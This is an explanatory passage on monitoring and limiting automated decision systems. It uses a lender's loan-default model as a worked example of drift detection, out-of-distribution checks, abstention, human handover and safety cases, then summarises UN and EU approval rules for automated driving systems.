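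Input monitoring also misses a change in the link between inputs and outcomes. Suppose a steep rise in rents doubles the default rate from 5% to 10% for loans made from January onwards, while applicants report the same incomes and debts as before. The lender makes 500 loans a month. It won't have complete twelve-month results for the January loans until the end of the following January, when it should find about 50 defaults instead of 25. By then it has made another 6,000 loans, which will produce 300 extra defaults and cost it

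300 × €5,000 × 0.6 = €900,000.

Early signs of trouble can shorten the delay. If a third of eventual defaulters miss a payment within three months, the lender would normally expect about 8 such borrowers among 500 loans but would now see about 17. That is nearly three standard deviations above normal, and the warning would come at the end of April, after 1,500 more loans instead of 6,000. This sign would disappear in a repayment halt, when nobody can miss a payment. Adding indicators also raises the number of false alarms. An analyst who checks 20 indicators a month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect one false alarm a month.

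Averages can hide serious harm to a small group. If the default rate among 1% of borrowers rises from 5% to 50%, the overall rate rises only from 5% to 5.45%. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC's November framework, notes that monitoring may cover both average performance and infrequent events that could do material harm.

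When monitoring reveals a problem, the lender can adjust or rebuild the model. Rebuilding takes months, so the lender might lower its cutoff from 8% to 6% in the meantime, even though it will then turn away some good borrowers.

### Operating limits and unfamiliar inputs

The lender can also restrict which applications the model may decide. Automated cars have a similar restriction, called an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the car may drive itself. A company might allow its cars on city streets in dry weather, for example, but not on icy roads. The lender might limit its model to loans below €10,000 for people with at least two years of credit history in the country, and send all other applications to a loan officer. The eleven newly arrived applicants would then be assessed by a loan officer instead of a model with almost no data on people like them. Fixed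 limits are easy to check, but they protect only against differences that someone thought to list.

Software can look for other unfamiliar cases by measuring how far an application is from the training data. It needs to consider inputs together, because each can be ordinary by itself while the combination is strange. Let z₁ and z₂ be an applicant's income and rent, measured in standard deviations from the average, and let ρ be the correlation between the two. A common measure of distance is

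d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

With ρ = 0.8, an applicant whose income and rent are both 1.5 standard deviations above average has a d² of 2.5. A second applicant, whose income is 1.5 standard deviations above average but whose rent is 1.5 below, has a d² of 22.5. If the inputs are normally distributed, a threshold of 9.2 flags about 1% of ordinary applicants, so the software would let the model decide the first application and send the second to a person.

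This kind of detector would miss the repayment halt entirely, because a customer with an ordinary income and no missed payments looks like most of the customers in the training data. Every application would pass when checked individually, but monitoring all the applications together would show that missed payments had almost vanished.

Another approach is to run several versions of a model and treat disagreement among them as a warning. This fails when all the versions share a gap in their training. For example, weather models trained without strong cyclones all forecast Hurricane Lee to be far weaker than it was. Newer AI ensembles do better, but up to about a fifth of the heat records of 2022 were still hotter than all their forecasts. These results come from weather forecasting, so they don't show how often this check would fail in lending.

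Even a good detector can create a lot of work. Suppose one application in 200 is unlike anything in the training data, and the detector catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of ordinary applications. Out of 10,000 applications, it would catch 45 of the 50 unfamiliar ones and raise about 500 false alarms. Only about one in twelve of the files sent to loan officers would be unfamiliar. The 90% figure is also uncertain, because testers can measure it only on the kinds of unfamiliar cases they have collected.

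### Abstention and handover

A model can also abstain, leaving uncertain decisions to somebody else. The lender might send every applicant with a predicted risk between 6% and 10% to a loan officer, since a small error could change those decisions. Abstaining doesn't catch mistakes made with high confidence. During the repayment halt, the model for second loans would never abstain, because it predicts a risk of 2% for everyone.

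Handover works only if the person taking over can do the job. Morrison Foerster distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves a decision before it takes effect, from a human on the loop, who watches the system and can step in. According to Steptoe's account of the OCC framework, people who oversee important decisions need enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. An officer who sees only a score and an "approve" button has little basis for disagreeing.

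The fallback also has to act in the time available. The lender can leave an application undecided overnight, but a car at 72 km/h needs a safe manoeuvre it can carry out before a person responds. Stopping isn't always safe, and the people on call may be overwhelmed, as Waymo found during the San Francisco power cut. An organisation therefore has to staff its fallback for days when many cases become unfamiliar at once, and pay for people who have little to do on ordinary days.

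American regulators have also begun asking banks how they limit and monitor AI agents and how they could switch them off, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in the Khaleej Times that relies on unnamed sources. A lender that switches off its model needs loan officers who still know how to make lending decisions without it.

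### Safety cases

By this stage, the lender has a back-test, two months of shadow running and a set of operating limits, but no single score that combines them. A safety case combines such evidence in a structured argument that states specific claims and the evidence for each. For example, the lender might claim that it can safely let the model decide 5% of applications for a year.

| Claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
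|---|---|---|
| About 5% of approved borrowers will default if conditions stay similar | Back-test on loans from year nine | It leaves out applicants whom the staff refused |
| The model handles live data correctly | Two months of shadow running | The data may change in other months |
| Unusual applications reach a loan officer | Trials with 50 unusual applications | Other kinds may pass unnoticed |
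| The lender can survive a complete failure of the model | A €1.5 million cap on the model's loans | Staff might raise the cap or fail to enforce it |

Writing the argument out like this makes it easier to attack. A critic can accept the back-test but object that it doesn't cover previously refused applicants. She might also object that no claim covers the reasons for refusals, which an applicant may have a legal right to know. The last claim is the most useful if something unprecedented happens, because it doesn't depend on the model being accurate.

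The organisation seeking approval usually writes the safety case, so it may choose claims that suit the evidence it already has. *Assessing a Safety Case* (2026), a paper on automated driving, describes a way to judge how well the evidence supports each claim and, from there, how credible the whole case is. An assessor still has to look for missing claims.

### Legal requirements for automated driving

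Vehicle regulators are making safety cases a legal requirement. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. Manufacturers will have to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026). The rules require a documented safety case and an audited system for managing safety, but they don't prescribe fixed test procedures.

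After the forum's vote, the approval regulation still has to go through an objection period before it can take effect. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the underlying agreement's member countries of draft Regulation No. 185. They have six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. A country that objects won't be bound by it.

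Under these rules, a manufacturer must show that its test methods are credible, including the simulator, the test track and the road tests, and not just report that its software passed a simulation, as Connected Automated Driving explains in *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This addresses the reality gap directly, though a simulator that matches ordinary driving well may still be wrong in an emergency.

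Authorities can run their own confirmatory tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an April 2026 European Commission proposal that explains how assessors should choose the scenarios. An assessor may consider the manufacturer's description of the system and the claims in its safety case, and may use simulation if the simulator can handle the scenario. When assessors choose their own scenarios, it is harder for a manufacturer to tune its software to a known test, but assessors still can't choose a scenario that nobody has thought of.

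The rules therefore continue to apply once cars are on the road. Manufacturers must report critical and significant occurrences, and the cars must record safety-relevant data. Japan's representative explained at a UN meeting in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation*, 2026). This is reasonable because a statistical test of fatal crashes would need hundreds of millions of miles of driving. It also means that some faults will be found only after they have caused an accident or a near miss.

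The European Union has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. In the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, legislators explain that these systems are too complex for performance tests alone. Manufacturers must also provide documents showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios throughout its lifetime, and the rules include criteria for judging simulation results. A separate UN regulation covers driver-assistance systems, which steer or brake while the driver stays responsible and must watch the road at all times. It has one annex on physical tests and another on the credibility of simulations, so manufacturers that use simulation must justify relying on it even when a human driver is the fallback.
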